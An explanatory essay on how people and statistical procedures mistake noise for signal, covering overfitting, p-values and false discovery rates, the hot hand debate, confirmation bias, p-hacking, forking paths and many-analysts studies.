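# Telling signal from noise in confident explanations by people and AI

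## What separates a signal from a pattern in noise?

Telling signal from noise means deciding whether a pattern in some data reflects a lasting feature of whatever produced the data, or only chance in one sample. This matters to anyone who reads explanations, because people and language models (AI systems trained to produce text, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT) can explain either kind of pattern with equal confidence. People are prone to apophenia, which is seeing a meaningful connection where there is none. Statistical procedures and AI systems produce the same false findings in different ways.

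### The tipster's record

A stock tipster writes to 1,024 strangers, telling half of them that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. A week later he drops the 512 people who got the wrong forecast, splits the rest in half and writes again. After ten rounds, one person is left who has received ten correct forecasts in a row, and the tipster writes to ask for her savings.

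Every forecast in her file is correct, and she can check them all against the closing prices. Like the investor in The Economist's *False hope* (2015), she will probably reason that ten correct calls have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being luck. That would be right if the guesser had written only to her, but he wrote to 1,024 people, using a method that gives one of them a perfect record whatever the market does. Her record therefore doesn't help predict the eleventh call, which has an even chance of being wrong. She would know this if she could see the other 1,023 files.

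In *Betting On Math*, Ellenberg looked for a real case of the fraud and found none. The closest was the magician Derren Brown's 2008 television stunt with horse-racing picks. Ellenberg describes incubated mutual funds as the legal counterpart. A company starts many funds in private, quietly closes the poor performers and opens the winners to the public with their strong records. Once open, these funds earn roughly as much as the median fund.

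A perfect record can arise by chance even when nobody sends out opposite forecasts on purpose. In *Over and under fitting*, Fleuret imagines an employer who tests candidates with ten yes/no questions. A candidate who guesses every answer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but among 1,000 guessers, the chance that at least one gets everything right is about 62%.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how quickly the same thing happens with trading strategies. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by how much the return varies. Suppose an analyst tries N independent strategies on one year of prices, all with a true ratio of zero. The best of them will still show a positive ratio, with an expected value below √(2 ln N). For N = 10 the expected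 value is 1.57. An investor can't interpret that figure without knowing N, and Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts almost never report it.

The portfolio manager D. Leinweber searched a United Nations data disc and found that the best single predictor of the S&P 500 share index was butter production in Bangladesh. He published this as a joke, but according to *The fair reward problem* (2019), he claims that people still contact him in earnest about using it.

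### Fitting ten points

The butter and the share prices did move together in the historical figures, but there was no reason to expect them to continue doing so. Signal is a regularity in data that would appear again in new data from the same source, and noise is variation that would not repeat. Anyone can verify that a pattern in noise is present in the data, so checking the same data more carefully does not expose it.

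Overfitting means fitting a model or a story so closely to a set of data, including its noise, that it predicts new data worse. An overfitted model has learned what *Challenges in the Analysis of Mass-Throughput Data* calls the "non-reproducible peculiarities of the specific sample".

In an invented example, a spring stretches 2 cm for every kilogram on its hook. Someone hangs 1 kg, 2 kg and so on up to 10 kg, and misreads the ruler by 1 cm each time, too high or too low at random. To avoid picking convenient errors, we take them from the digits of π (3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and so on). An odd digit means the reading is 1 cm too high, and an even digit means it is 1 cm too low. The ten readings are 3, 5, 5, 9, 11, 13, 13, 15, 19 and 21 cm.

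The best straight line, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared misses, is

stretch = 0.60 + 1.96 × weight

and its typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is 0.91 cm. A ninth-degree polynomial is a curve with terms up to the ninth power of the weight, which gives it ten adjustable coefficients. It passes through all ten points and misses by nothing. On this evidence the polynomial looks like the better account of the spring.

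Suppose the same weights are hung again, with ruler errors taken from the next ten digits of π. The line typically misses the new readings by 0.96 cm and the polynomial by 1.41 cm. The polynomial does much worse at weights outside the original set. At 1.5 kg, where the true stretch is 3 cm, it predicts 10.3 cm. At 11 kg, where the true stretch is 22 cm, it predicts 293 cm, while the line predicts 22.2 cm. The polynomial fit the errors in the original readings as closely as it fit the spring's true stretch, and it had to bend sharply to do so.

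A general result lies behind these numbers. Take a least-squares fit with p adjustable coefficients and n readings, where the noise has variance σ² and the model is able to express the true relation. The average squared miss is σ²(1 − p/n) on the readings that went into the fit and σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh readings at the same weights. The gap is 2σ²p/n, so it grows with flexibility and shrinks with sample size. For the spring, σ² is 1:

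| Model | Readings | Expected squared miss, old readings | Expected squared miss, fresh readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (p = 2) | 10 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial (p = 10) | 10 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Straight line (p = 2) | 100 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial (p = 10) | 100 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

With a hundred readings, ten at each weight, the ninth-degree polynomial adds little error at those weights. With only ten readings, one at each weight, it is useless. Its perfect fit is not evidence for it, because some ninth-degree polynomial passes through any ten values at ten different weights, even ten digits from a telephone number.

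The rule that more coefficients mean more overfitting has a modern exception. Many machine-learning models have far more adjustable numbers than data points and still predict well. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) discusses this pattern, which is usually called double descent. Error on new data rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training point, and it can fall again beyond that size. A perfect fit is still not evidence that a model predicts well, because a model at the peak in error, which predicts badly, and a much larger one, which may predict well, can both fit every training point exactly. New readings show how well a model predicts, provided nobody then uses those same readings to choose between models.

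### From a p-value to the share of findings that are true

Researchers often want to know whether an effect exists, such as whether a drug beats a placebo. The standard tool is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one seen if there were no effect and the analysis had been fixed beforehand. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is at or below 0.05. A false positive is a reported effect that does not exist.

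Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated 100,000 comparisons between two groups of 16 observations with identical true means. Five per cent of the comparisons were significant, all of them false positives. This is the rate that a significance threshold of 0.05 is defined to give when there is no real difference.

The trouble starts when a reader turns the definition round and takes p = 0.05 to mean a 5% chance that the finding is false. The p-value is a probability worked out on the assumption that there is no effect, and it cannot also be the probability of that assumption. To get from one to the other takes two more numbers. The first is the prior, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. The second is power, the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there. Then

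share of positive findings that are true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 10%, power of 80% and a threshold of 5%. Of these hypotheses, 100 are true, and the tests detect 80 of them. The other 900 are false, but 5% of them, or 45, also come out positive. Only 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64%, are therefore true, even though every test was done properly.

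The share of positive findings that are true depends heavily on statistical power and on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If power drops to 30%, which *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* describes as common in published neuroscience, only 40% of positive findings are true. If instead half of all tested hypotheses are true, Colquhoun puts the share of positive findings that are false at only 6%. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, considers a search of 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just passes the 5% threshold has about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten.

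Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but are published as positive. In the example of the 1,000 hypotheses, a bias of 10% lowers the share of positive findings that are true from 64% to 39%.

Any estimate of how much of the literature is false therefore depends on its inputs, and the claim in the title of Ioannidis's paper depends on the priors and biases he assumes for each field. Colquhoun later stressed this too, conceding in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* that researchers hardly ever have a valid figure for the prior. An observed p of 0.005 leaves a 3.4% risk of a false positive if the prior was 50%, and 24% if it was 10%. The formula is still useful without an exact prior, because it shows how probable the hypothesis must have been beforehand for a significant result to deserve much trust.

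### Shuffling the labels

The formula holds only if the procedure's false-positive rate is actually 5%. A null test checks this by running the same procedure on data known to contain no effect and counting how often it reports one. Shuffling the labels in a real dataset can produce such data.

Suppose a gardener picks three of six tomato plants at random and gives them fertiliser. These three grow to 14, 13 and 11 cm and the others to 12, 10 and 9 cm, so the fertilised plants are 2.33 cm taller on average. If we keep the six heights and reassign the three "fertilised" labels at random, any link between the new labels and height is due to chance. There are 20 ways to assign the labels, and the table shows the real one and four others.

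| Labels | "Fertilised" plants (cm) | Other plants (cm) | Difference in averages (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 14, 13, 11 | 12, 10, 9 | +2.33 |
| Shuffled | 14, 13, 12 | 11, 10, 9 | +3.00 |
| Shuffled | 13, 12, 10 | 14, 11, 9 | +0.33 |
| Shuffled | 14, 10, 9 | 13, 12, 11 | −1.00 |
| Shuffled | 12, 10, 9 | 14, 13, 11 | −2.33 |

Two of the 20 arrangements give a difference of +2.33 or more, so if the fertiliser did nothing, we would see a difference at least this large 10% of the time. This 10% is the p-value, which we can find by counting arrangements, without a formula.

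The null test has to cover everything the gardener would have done. If she would also have announced a discovery if the fertilised plants were shorter by the same amount, four of the 20 arrangements count and the figure is 20%. The figure is higher because she was prepared to report more results, even though the heights are the same.

Bailey and colleagues ran a null test of this kind on a search for seasonal trading rules. They generated about four years of daily prices from a random walk, which has no real seasonal patterns, and had a program try, by their count, 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. In *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (2016), they tested a similar winner on new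 random prices, and its ratio fell from 1.59 to −0.18.

### What an explanation rules out

The spring, butter and trading rule examples all raise the question of whether the explanation could have failed. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler criticized psychologists who supported their theories by showing how closely the curves matched the data. They argued that a good fit doesn't show what a reader most needs to know, which is what results the theory could not have fitted and how firmly the data rule those results out. The straight line passes this test. It could not have fitted a spring that stiffened sharply at 6 kg, though the polynomial could have, and readings accurate to 1 cm would have shown the stiffening.

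Roberts and Pashler added that they knew of no lasting theory whose early support came from good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that anyone could see how the data might have contradicted Kepler's theory, and they criticized the three examples from psychology. Their historical claim is somewhat hard to test, since they can reclassify any counterexample as a theory that could have failed. The underlying rule holds up better: a fit strongly supports a theory only if the theory might plausibly have failed the test. Vanpaemel (2020) builds on this rule in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*.

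The same rule applies to explanations in words. A commentator writes that shares fell because investors feared higher interest rates. Had shares risen, he could have written that investors had shrugged off those fears. Because his explanation fits both outcomes, neither is evidence for it. If he says instead that shares will fall on any day when the central bank raises rates by more than forecasters expected, a single such day without a fall would prove him wrong.

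An explanation can be testable without being simple or right. The ninth-degree polynomial could have fit any values for the ten readings. Once those readings have fixed its coefficients, though, it predicts a specific stretch for the next weight: 293 cm at 11 kg. Hanging that weight on the spring is enough to refute it.

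## Why do people see patterns in noise and feel sure of them?

### From psychosis to an everyday habit

The word apophenia comes from psychiatry. According to *Theory of the remission process of schizophrenia (Nakai)*, Klaus Conrad, a German army doctor early in the Second World War, described the first stages of schizophrenia among soldiers. In his 1958 account he called the opening stage trema, comparing it to an actor's tension before a performance. The patient feels that something is about to happen but cannot tell what. *Making sense of "senseless actions" in relation to criminal insanity* explains that neutral events and remarks start to seem significant, often as if they referred to him. In the next stage, apophany, he feels he has found out what it all means. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* describes this as a revelation that relieves an unbearable sense of doom, and traces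 the name to Greek words for "away from" and "to show".

Psychologists now use apophenia for something much milder and more common. A gambler who thinks the roulette wheel is favouring red tonight is not deluded in Conrad's sense. But, as in Conrad's description, he seems to feel certain as soon as he sees the meaning, before anyone has tested it. This everyday habit has more ordinary causes, some of which can be studied in experiments.

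### What people expect chance to look like

If you toss a fair coin 20 times, the chance of at least four identical results in a row is 77%, and the chance of at least five is 46%. Most people expect fewer and shorter runs.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1971 that people believe in a "law of small numbers", meaning they expect even a short sequence to resemble the process that produced it. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) describes two errors that follow from this belief. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair commits the gambler's fallacy, expecting tails after a run of heads to restore the balance. Someone who is unsure about the process sees the same run and decides that it can't be chance. Tversky and Kahneman found that even academic researchers badly underestimated how large a sample their own experiments needed, so training offers limited protection.

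### The hot hand

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky applied this idea to basketball in 1985. Nearly all players, coaches and fans believed in the "hot hand", meaning that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. The researchers had 26 players from Cornell University's teams shoot, most of them 100 times, from a distance at which each made about half of their shots. On average, players hit 49% after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49), and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was a cognitive illusion. For three decades this was the academic consensus and a favourite textbook example of people seeing patterns in noise.

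Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, showed that the measure was biased against finding a hot hand. Their simplest illustration uses three flips of a fair coin. Whenever a flip comes up heads, write down the next flip, and at the end work out the share of heads among the flips written down. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
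|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The first two sequences give nothing to write down. The average share over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

or about 42%, although every flip had a 50% chance of heads.

Pooling the flips shows that earlier flips don't affect later ones. Of the eight flips written down in the table, four are heads. The bias comes from working out the share of heads within each sequence and then averaging those shares. The average gives HHH, which supplies two heads, the same weight as HTT, which supplies one tail. Heads that follow heads tend to bunch together in a few sequences, so this method gives them too little weight.

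Gilovich and colleagues had calculated a share for each player and then averaged the shares. The bias shrinks as sequences get longer but grows with the length of the streak, and with streaks of three it is still large after 100 shots. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that a player with a constant 50% chance should appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. A gap near zero is therefore a sign of streaky shooting. When they corrected for each player's number of shots and overall accuracy, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13 (p < 0.01). For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) in 2015–16 was 12 points above the median. Miller and Sanjurjo also shuffled each player's hits and misses, as in the null test with the tomato plants. The shuffled sequences have the same bias as the real one, so the comparison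 is fair, and it gave a similar result.

The three experts had dismissed a signal as noise because of a mistaken intuition about random sequences, which is what they had accused the fans of. Miller and Sanjurjo informally asked other researchers, and nearly all of them made the same mistake, expecting the share of heads after heads to average one half.

### How much of the hot hand is left?

The correction doesn't establish that most players get hot. Ritzwoller and Romano reanalyzed the Cornell data and, after adjusting for testing 26 people, consistently found significant streakiness in only one, listed as Shooter 109. He missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. Without him, only one of their eight tests on the whole group stayed significant at the 5% level.

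The Cornell experiment was also too small to show that hot hands are rare, though they may be. Ritzwoller and Romano consider it generous to assume that half of all players shoot 3.8 percentage points better after three hits and 3.8 points worse after three misses. Even then, their approximation implies that an experiment would need about 17,000 shots for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The Cornell players took 2,515, and none of the four shooting experiments that Ritzwoller and Romano reviewed had enough shots.

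Real games supply far more shots, but players who feel hot choose harder ones, and defenders react. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, tried to allow for this by estimating each shot's chance of success from features such as its distance and the nearest defender. In two NBA seasons with roughly 200,000 shots each, some players beat the model's estimate after a run of hits. Kemba Walker beat it by about 11 percentage points after three in a row, although on only 62 shots. The average player did slightly worse than estimated. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, found non-random patterns in five seasons of free throws, but suspected that these arose because players have better and worse periods, rather than because one hit makes the next more likely.

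People can also go wrong in the other direction. *From streaks to synergies* (Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the hot hand "partially rehabilitated" and reports that NBA teams won 54.5% of the games that followed a win. It treats the excess over 50% as a sign that winning is self-reinforcing. But good teams win more often, so they play more of the games that follow a win. If teams' true chances of winning varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, they would win 54.5% of those games even without momentum. The paper's other test is better because it shuffles results within each team's season, which preserves each team's win rate. In that test, winning streaks of six were about 15% more common than chance would produce, and there was no clear excess of losing streaks.

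The blog post *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015) argues that two of the three findings from 1985 survive, namely that fans think the effect is much larger than it is and that they see it even in completely random sequences. Miller and Sanjurjo are less willing to call the beliefs wrong. In an experiment with semi-professional players, those whom teammates ranked as streakiest tended to be the streakiest, although the teammates had not watched the shooting. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that nobody has yet measured the beliefs and the effect in comparable terms. I think that some players are streaky some of the time, and that we don't yet know how far fans exaggerate this.

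### Tests that can only say yes

People also settle on wrong rules when chance plays no part, so misjudging chance can't be the whole explanation. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he would tell them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they felt confident of it.

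A typical participant in Wason's experiment guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. He is told that both fit the rule. After a few more successes he announces his guess, but it is wrong because Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most participants announced at least one wrong rule before they found the right one.

Every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a participant who tries only triples that fit his guess will always hear "yes". To discover that his guess is wrong, he has to try a triple that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 3. Trying triples that fit the guess can work for other rules. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers below ten", then 8, 10, 12 would have exposed the mistake. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule, and the participant can't know beforehand whether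 it is. Meanwhile, his confidence grows with each "yes", even though none of the triples he tried could have gotten a "no".

Wason later devised a card task in which participants check a rule such as "every card with a vowel on the front has an odd number on the back". A card showing an even number would break the rule if it had a vowel on its other side. The essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 228 experiments in which only about 25% of participants chose the card that could disprove the rule. Some of them may have read the rule differently from the experimenters, but the essay attributes most of the effect to simple association, with people turning over vowels and odd numbers because the rule mentions them.

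### Wanting an answer to be true

Wason's participants had no stake in any particular rule. When people do have a stake, they tend, mostly unconsciously, to reach conclusions that are comfortable or useful, which is called motivated reasoning. Researchers usually study it by showing people arguments for and against something they already believe. Across studies of political bias, the essay estimates, people rate the quality of evidence they agree with about 8% to 16% higher, roughly the difference between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. When they can choose what to read, the odds that they pick something on their own side are nearly double.

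In 2006, Taber and Lodge found much larger effects, of 30% to 40%, among knowledgeable people with strong political beliefs, even though they had told participants to set their feelings aside and be objective. The most committed participants spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments against their own side, and afterwards wrote down mostly attacks on those arguments. This probably feels like careful scrutiny to the people doing it, which may be why it leaves them more certain.

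Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Someone who has good reason to think a claim is unlikely should demand more evidence for it, just as a significant result deserves less trust when few of the hypotheses being tested are true. If two camps in an experiment rate the same study differently, that alone doesn't show whether they are protecting their beliefs or applying different priors.

Replication attempts have also cast doubt on two of the field's best-known claims. One was the "backfire effect", in which contrary evidence was supposed to strengthen people's beliefs. It appeared in a study about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but Wood and Porter (2019) could not reproduce it even on fairly similar topics. The other was "motivated numeracy", the finding that people who are good with numbers are more biased about politically charged data. According to the essay, it did not replicate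 either. Even so, intelligence and expertise don't usually reduce the bias.

### Does losing control make people see patterns?

*Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control saw more images in visual noise, more false correlations in stock market information and more conspiracies. The finding somewhat resembles Conrad's description of patients who find relief in an explanation.

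Later tests did not support the idea that lacking control makes people see illusory patterns. In *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, Van Elk and Lodder (2018) ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect living agents. They found no effect in any of them, and their Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect. When they redid an earlier meta-analysis, they found a fairly small effect and strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that positive results had been more likely to be published. Another experiment, *Rationality and perception*, found that participants made to feel a lack of control became more cautious about reporting patterns.

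The laboratory evidence no longer supports the 2008 claim, but it doesn't prove that control is irrelevant. Van Elk and Lodder mainly doubt the usual method of asking people to recall an event from their lives, because this may have little effect on how much control they feel. People whose lives really are out of control might react differently.

Langer reported in 1975 that people who chose their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it, and many took this to show an illusion of control over chance. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) points out that they may instead have liked the football player or symbol on the ticket they picked, or expected to regret giving it away if it won.

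### When false alarms are cheap

Some evolutionary psychologists argue that seeing too many patterns can be a good policy. Suppose you hear a rustle in the grass. Running from nothing costs 1 unit of effort, and staying put when there is a snake costs 99. If p is the probability of a snake, running is the better choice when

p × 99 > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p is above 1%. Suppose p is 2%. Over 100 rustles, someone who always runs pays 98 units for false alarms, and someone who never runs pays 198 for two bites. The runner is wrong 98 times out of 100 and still comes out ahead.

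The arithmetic is right, but people tend to take too much from it. It justifies running, even for someone who correctly believes that there is probably no snake, but it doesn't justify feeling sure. The result also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If running from nothing does 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 4.8%, and at 2% it is better to stay. An investor who trades on every apparent pattern pays a fee each time, and a doctor who treats every suspicious reading exposes healthy patients to side effects.

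The argument has another weakness as an explanation of how human minds evolved. Nobody knows how much false alarms and misses harmed our ancestors, and if we can assume any level of harm, the argument can explain too much caution as easily as too little. A real test would require someone to measure those harms before looking at the bias.

### Do people literally overfit?

People sometimes overfit in the same sense as the ninth-degree polynomial. Suppose a fan watches a player take 20 shots and decides that the player is hot after two hits, except when he shoots from the left or has just come back from the bench. The fan then uses this theory to predict the next 20 shots. If the theory predicts the first 20 shots better than the player's overall shooting percentage does, but reliably predicts new ones worse, the fan has overfitted. We can establish this from the fan's predictions without knowing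 how his brain works.

The mathematics of overfitting applies less well to people's explanations. The expected gap between the errors on old and new readings depended on the number of adjustable coefficients, and nobody can count the coefficients in a fan's theory, let alone in a historian's account of why a war began. If the account makes no predictions, we also can't measure its error on new data, and "overfitting" is only an analogy.

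The polynomial is a poor analogy for several of the mistakes above. Wason's participants had no noise to fit. The gambler's expectation of tails came from a belief he held before the first toss. The motivated reasoner gives unwelcome data too little weight, whereas the polynomial was fitted too closely to its data. More data therefore won't correct all of these mistakes. A hundred readings reduced the polynomial's overfitting over the range of weights they covered, but a hundred more triples like 8, 10, 12 would only have made Wason's participants more confident of the wrong rule.

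## How can careful data analysis produce a false finding?

### Many tests

A researcher who knows all about apophenia and motivated reasoning can still report a false finding, because every test she runs gives chance another opportunity to produce one. Suppose she wants to know whether a vitamin pill improves any of several measures of health, and in fact it improves none of them. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others, then all k of them find nothing with probability 0.95^k, and

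chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

If each independent test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 tests, 64% for 20, and 99.4% for 100. Bennett and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2009 by finding statistically significant patterns in a brain scan of a dead salmon.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each would have to reach p = 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive would fall back to just under 5%. But researchers can apply the correction only if they know the number of tests. The tipster knew he had written to 1,024 people, whereas researchers often don't know how many analyses they would have been willing to report.

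### Four common liberties

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how often research choices that psychologists regarded as normal could produce a false finding. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 sets of random data, starting from 20 people per group, with no real difference between the groups. They then counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level.

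| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes, then test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Test 20 people per group and, if the result is not significant, add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Test with or without an adjustment for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, then compare any two or look for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
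| All of the above | 60.7% |

The first figure would be 14% if the three tests were independent. It is lower because the two outcomes are correlated, so their tests tend to agree. The last figure is so high because each liberty multiplies the number of possible analyses. If the researcher can combine every choice with every other, she has 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 ways to analyze one experiment.

Many researchers have thought it harmless to check their results while still collecting data, and about 70% of behavioural scientists in one survey admitted to using such checks to decide when to stop. In simulations, a researcher who started with 10 people per group and tested again after every addition, up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22% of the time.

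Simmons and colleagues also ran real experiments. In one, they reported that 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for father's age, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles were younger, at an average of 20.1 years against 21.5 (p = 0.04). A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so the effect is false, even though every number in the report was correct.

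The same paper then reports that the full study had 34 students and a third song. The researchers had checked the results after every ten or so participants, with no fixed stopping point. They had also asked ten other questions, including the students' political orientation and the square root of 100, which gave them other outcomes and adjustments to try. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was 0.9 years and p was 0.33.

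A 60.7% false-positive rate could make most of a field's positive findings false. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, the tests still detect 80 of the 100 true ones, but 546 of the 900 false ones also come out positive. Only 80 of the 626 positive findings, or 13%, are true, compared with 64% when researchers fixed their analyses beforehand. This calculation assumes that power stays at 80%, but the liberties that raise the false-positive rate also make real effects easier to detect. Even with 100% power, only 15% of positive findings would be true.

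These figures apply to researchers who take all four liberties every time. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many later articles cited the 2011 paper as a sign that false positives are common in the psychological literature. The simulation can't establish that, because the true rate also depends on how often researchers take these liberties and how many of their hypotheses are right.

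The three researchers later named the practice p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the wanted result and reporting only that one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) admit that they had done it too. They recall that everyone had thought of it as a minor wrong, like jaywalking, until the simulations showed that it was more like robbing a bank.

They also explain that outsiders can look for a run of successful small studies, which would require p-hacking or implausible luck. If an effect is real and each study has 30% power, meaning a 30% chance of detecting it, five studies will all be significant only about once in 400 attempts. Many psychology experiments have had low power because they were small. Twenty people per group, for example, are too few to detect reliably that men weigh more than women.

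### One analysis, many paths

Forking paths are the many defensible choices in an analysis, made after seeing the data, that can each change the result. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that running only one analysis, as many researchers can truthfully say they did, doesn't make the p-value valid if those researchers would have run a different analysis on different data.

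Suppose a teacher tests a new method that has no effect. She plots the exam results, sees that the gap between the new method and the old one is larger among girls than among boys, and runs a single test, on the girls. Had the gap been larger among boys, she would have tested the boys instead. If the two groups are equally large and equally variable, her test is significant whenever a test of either group would have been. With a 5% significance threshold, her false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A colleague who tests both groups and hides the weaker result has the same rate.

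Gelman and Loken's main real-world example is a 2013 paper by Beall and Tracy, who surveyed 100 women online and 24 students. They defined peak fertility as days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle and reported that women on those days were three times as likely to wear red or pink as women on all other days. In the same journal that year, Durante and colleagues published a similar study of fertility and voting, but compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. A pattern in red alone, in pink alone or in only one of the two samples would also have fitted Beall and Tracy's theory.

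Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis based on earlier work, including their own. Gelman and Loken believe them. But a single scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones, and Beall and Tracy had not recorded beforehand which of these would count as support. The gardener with the tomato plants had the same problem, because she would also have reported the opposite result if she had found it.

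A p-value refers to data that nobody saw, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with those data. For that reason, it isn't unfair to judge researchers by analyses they never ran, though Gelman and Loken concede that this sounds paradoxical. A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can't tell which other analyses a researcher would have run, even if they can list the possibilities, so they can't calculate the correct p-value. The argument removes a reason for believing a finding without showing that the finding is false, and Gelman and Loken acknowledge this about the studies they criticize.

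### Why sincerity gives no protection

The honest teacher and her dishonest colleague had the same false-positive rate, because the rate depends only on which result a researcher would report for each possible set of data, whatever the researcher's motives.

The honest researcher is in one respect worse off than someone who has run 20 tests, knows it, and could apply a correction. The teacher has seen only one set of data, and each choice seemed to follow from her theory, so it doesn't occur to her that there is anything to correct.

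Simmons and colleagues blame false findings on ambiguous choices combined with the desire for a significant result. In about 30 articles from one journal, they found that researchers measuring reaction times had discarded responses as too fast if they took less than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, depending on the article. The cut-offs for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Since all of these are defensible, a researcher who tries two cut-offs can sincerely conclude, through motivated reasoning, that the one that gave a significant result was right.

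### The same data in many hands

Some researchers have given the same data to many teams to see how much defensible choices can change a result. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of four European countries and included the number of red cards each player had received from each referee. Each team's result can be expressed as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means that players with the darkest and lightest skin have the same odds of a red card, and 1.3 means that the odds are 30% higher for those with the darkest.

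Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant effect. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, and the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their ratings of each other's work readily explained the differences.

The teams disagreed less than these figures suggest. The highest estimate had a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that the data do not rule out) from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was compatible with almost any effect. Twenty-two of the 29 estimates lay between 1.10 and 1.48. Some of the disagreement also arose because several teams made the questionable choice to adjust for each player's club or league, although the data gave only his current one and the red cards came from his whole career. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021)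 reanalysed the project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and questioned the sweeping conclusions many people had drawn from it.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using surveys from 31 countries. The organizers promised co-authorship whatever the results, and each team had to submit its plan before running its models. About a quarter of the 1,253 estimates showed a significant fall in support, 17% showed a significant rise, and the rest were not significant. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

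Breznau and colleagues then tried to predict the estimates from 107 decisions the teams had made and from the researchers' expertise and beliefs. About 95% of the variation remained unexplained. Each team's code determines its estimates, so the teams' choices must produce the variation. Presumably many small choices combine in ways that a list of decisions doesn't capture.

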